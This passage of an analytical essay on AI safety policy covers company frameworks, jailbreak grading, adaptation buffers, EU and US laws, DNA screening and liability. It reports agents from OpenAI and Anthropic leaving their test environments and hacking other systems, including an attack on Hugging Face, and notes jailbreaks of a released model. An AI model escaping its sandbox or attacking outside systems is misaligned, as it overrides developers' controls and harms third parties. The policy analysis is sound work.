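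| OpenAI | Does not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and also needs safeguards during the development of a "Critical" one | May adjust its requirements |
| Google | Releases the model only when it judges the remaining risk acceptable | May count the rivals' models as a reason why its own adds little risk of misuse |

A conditional release rule specifies the safeguard that must be in place before release. Only Anthropic's rule for known weapons clearly does this, by requiring classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers. The standard is specific, but classifiers that meet it can still be beaten.

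Google waits until a model reaches the threshold to choose safeguards, because it can't always predict what will work. It therefore avoids committing in advance to a device that fails, as the US Treasury did with the Evans boiler guard. But this approach also lets Google decide which safeguards are sufficient. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

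These rules bind only the company that wrote them, and that company can change them. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to adequate safeguards whatever other developers did. It then separated its own plans from the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry. By July, it had issued five versions of the policy. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

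Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the danger, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies to a close race in which some rivals are careless, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it has not committed to one.

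### Whether a rival's weakness is a good excuse

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about competitors soon after the company introduced it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for using the clause. The company must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it, whereas OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the others.

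The excuse is fairly good for misuse. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, an attacker will use that one, and a second unguarded model adds little danger. It is much worse for accidents. Suppose five developers each run a 1 per cent risk a year of a serious accident with their own systems. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent,

so each careless developer adds nearly a full percentage point, however careless the others are.

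Google's framework fits this distinction quite well. Its release rule lets the company consider other models when it judges the danger of misuse, but the corresponding rule for models that could automate AI research doesn't mention other models. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover both kinds of harm, and the company refuses to follow them alone in either case.

### How well companies have kept their rules

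In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the risk from these lapses as minimal. The company also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have improved the tests, as Anthropic argues, but a dangerous ability could also go unnoticed for longer.

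OpenAI delayed some work on Astra when it suspected a Critical rating, so its framework has affected at least one important decision. But the framework requires safeguards during development only from the Critical level, and OpenAI gave no model that rating before Astra, so the prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July had not triggered the requirement. OpenAI had also been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest, not every test or training run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, and staff must pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

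In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. This requirement would apply before the model is finished, so it would cover prototypes that a company never means to release. OpenAI's capacity to carry out its rules is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

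### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available for every other safeguard. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which the company reaches if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate because of automation. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which three times as much computing and three times better algorithms make training 9 times more effective. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be

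9² = 81 times.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A safety report dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report was about a single model and the filing was about where the research is heading.

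METR had published its own assessment five days before the filing. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic could have warned people sooner, but it doesn't prove that the company crossed the line earlier, because well-specified tasks are only part of what a model can do. Outsiders can't easily settle whether it did, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

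Anthropic's plans for this level include doing unusually ambitious security research, keeping complete records of important development work, regularly testing its models' behaviour, and publishing a risk report that an outside expert reviews, but crossing the threshold does not oblige it to stop. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December. The word "expect" in the threshold is valuable because a company that had to wait until it observed a doubling would start preparing only when it had half as long to prepare.

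### Giving defenders a head start

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that nobody can keep a dangerous AI capability scarce for long. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first monitor a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

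Toner therefore proposes to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. The period is longer if people can see the capability coming. With F months of warning before the first model has it, and G months before an open-weight model catches up,

time to prepare = F + G.

Better tests and forecasts increase F. Keeping the newest models private for a time increases G, and Toner supports limited delays for that reason. During the buffer, governments could, for example, stockpile protective equipment, improve the screening of DNA orders, or help power companies strengthen their computer systems.

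Project Glasswing and OpenAI's access scheme put part of this into practice by giving selected defenders the strongest models first. Both schemes are voluntary, and the companies mostly choose who takes part. Defenders without access, such as Hugging Face in July, may be no better prepared than before. In its post about restoring Fable 5, Anthropic also promised the US government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

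The buffer may be too short for defenders to finish their work. AISI estimates that G for hacking was only four to seven months in mid-2026. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, a quarter are still vulnerable after four months and about 9 per cent after seven. An attacker needs only one vulnerable system. Replacing old equipment in a power station or testing a vaccine can take much longer.

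Toner admits that her approach may fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together, but she thinks it is better than trying to restrict access indefinitely. She does not expect it to work as well against AI systems that escape human control. There may be no buffer for that danger, because the first system with the ability is also the one that might cause the harm.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed a shared scale for grading jailbreaks. It could reduce the time companies and officials spend arguing about them, as they did over Fable 5 in June. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. Companies could use it to decide which known jailbreaks to fix first, but it would not reveal unknown ones.

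### The new laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. It applies to any company that sells such models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is enough to matter without shutting it down. The threat may therefore be more credible than that of the fines American carmakers faced in the 1970s.

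By early December, the Commission had not yet shown how it would use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after agents from both companies had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could include such tests. If they are right, the law covers risks to customers but not risks that arise in a developer's laboratory.

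California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. This makes a company's own safety commitments legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law specifies which safeguards a model must have.

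A company that is legally bound to keep its promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the California law in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a separate document for the California and EU rules, and OpenAI (2026) notes that its main framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Those practices remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but only some of those it uses internally. For internal use, it considers the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

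The laws still make it harder for a developer to have no policy, and regulators can enforce the promises that developers publish. Legislators could go further by requiring a minimum level of protection.

Many people worry that such rules will protect large firms from competition, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions in sales. The EU can fine a firm with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover, compared with 3 per cent for a large firm. California partly addresses this by applying its main duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. That limit is reasonable while only rich companies can train the most dangerous models, but Toner's point about falling costs implies that it will cover less of the danger each year.

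Rules can also slow safeguards. If a regulator had to approve every change to a classifier, a company might wait months to install a fix its engineers finished in days. A performance standard largely avoids this problem, because the regulator checks the result and the company can change the method whenever it likes.

### Duties to screen DNA orders

Software for screening DNA orders already works well on known hazards, so the remaining task is mostly to get DNA suppliers to use it. The United States has tried to do this with a 2024 federal framework that required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

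Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant, so a condition on grants wouldn't stop them from ordering DNA from a company that doesn't screen. The NIH's 1976 rules also didn't reach people without grants, but they were meant to prevent accidents, and most of the people likely to cause one worked in laboratories with grants. To prevent misuse, the law has to require every seller of DNA to screen orders. The European Commission proposed such a requirement in its Biotech Act of December 2025.

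Sellers object that universal screening of DNA orders adds cost and delay to harmless ones, and that a determined buyer can evade it by splitting an order among several companies or using a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. The risk of evasion is a good reason to cover the machines too and to let companies compare suspicious orders. Both objections are weaker as arguments for voluntary screening, because under a voluntary system a company that screens loses impatient customers to one that doesn't.

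### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

This is a favourable case for liability. The harm has happened, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents caused it, and the company can afford to pay. OpenAI's account may also help the state show that the attack was foreseeable, since staff had seen warning signs in May. If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to isolate and monitor their tests. A victory would do less to prevent a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

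The suit could also discourage honesty. OpenAI published a detailed timeline of its failures, and other companies may decide to record and disclose less. California's incident-reporting law reduces that danger for the incidents it covers, because developers have to report them anyway. Legislators could reduce it further by limiting the use in court of safety reports that companies file promptly, while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. A slow case might also delay safeguards, as lawsuits over medical devices delayed new products. In early December the suit is less than three weeks old, so it is too soon to know whether any of this will happen.

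### The argument for a pause

Some critics think that all these policies attempt the impossible, because a society would need protection in every field where AI might do serious harm. Suppose there are five such fields, and in each one the chance of having adequate protection in time is 90 per cent. If the chances are independent, all five will be ready with a probability of

0.9⁵ = 59 per cent.

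In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligent systems. It has not become law.

Unlike any single safeguard, a pause would help in every field, including those that nobody has thought of. But it would have to bind nearly every capable developer, in China as well as the United States, because developers it didn't bind would go on creating the hazards. It would not remove dangerous models that people had already downloaded. Gan's model suggests that a pause achieves little unless researchers use the time productively, so the case for research funding is at least as strong with a pause as without one. Rules that let a government inspect large developers would help enforce a pause.

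The table lists the evidence for each policy and the stage of the lag on which it acts.

| Policy | Stage | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public research funding | Invention | Records of spending; few results so far |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Invention and early adoption | Vaccine precedent; simple economic reasoning |
| Company thresholds | Exposure before a safeguard is ready | Release records and companies' own reports |
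| Trusted access and adaptation buffers | Preparation before a capability spreads | Release records; AISI's comparison of open and closed models |
| EU AI Act | Adoption, with some pressure to invent | Statistical studies of rules in other industries; no decided AI case |
| California and New York laws | Adoption and disclosure | Published frameworks; no measured effect on harm |
| Duties to screen DNA orders | Adoption | Controlled tests of the software, but not of the duties |
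| Liability | Invention and adoption | Statistical studies of other products; California's suit is pending |
| Pause in development | Exposure before a safeguard is ready | Economic models; the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA |
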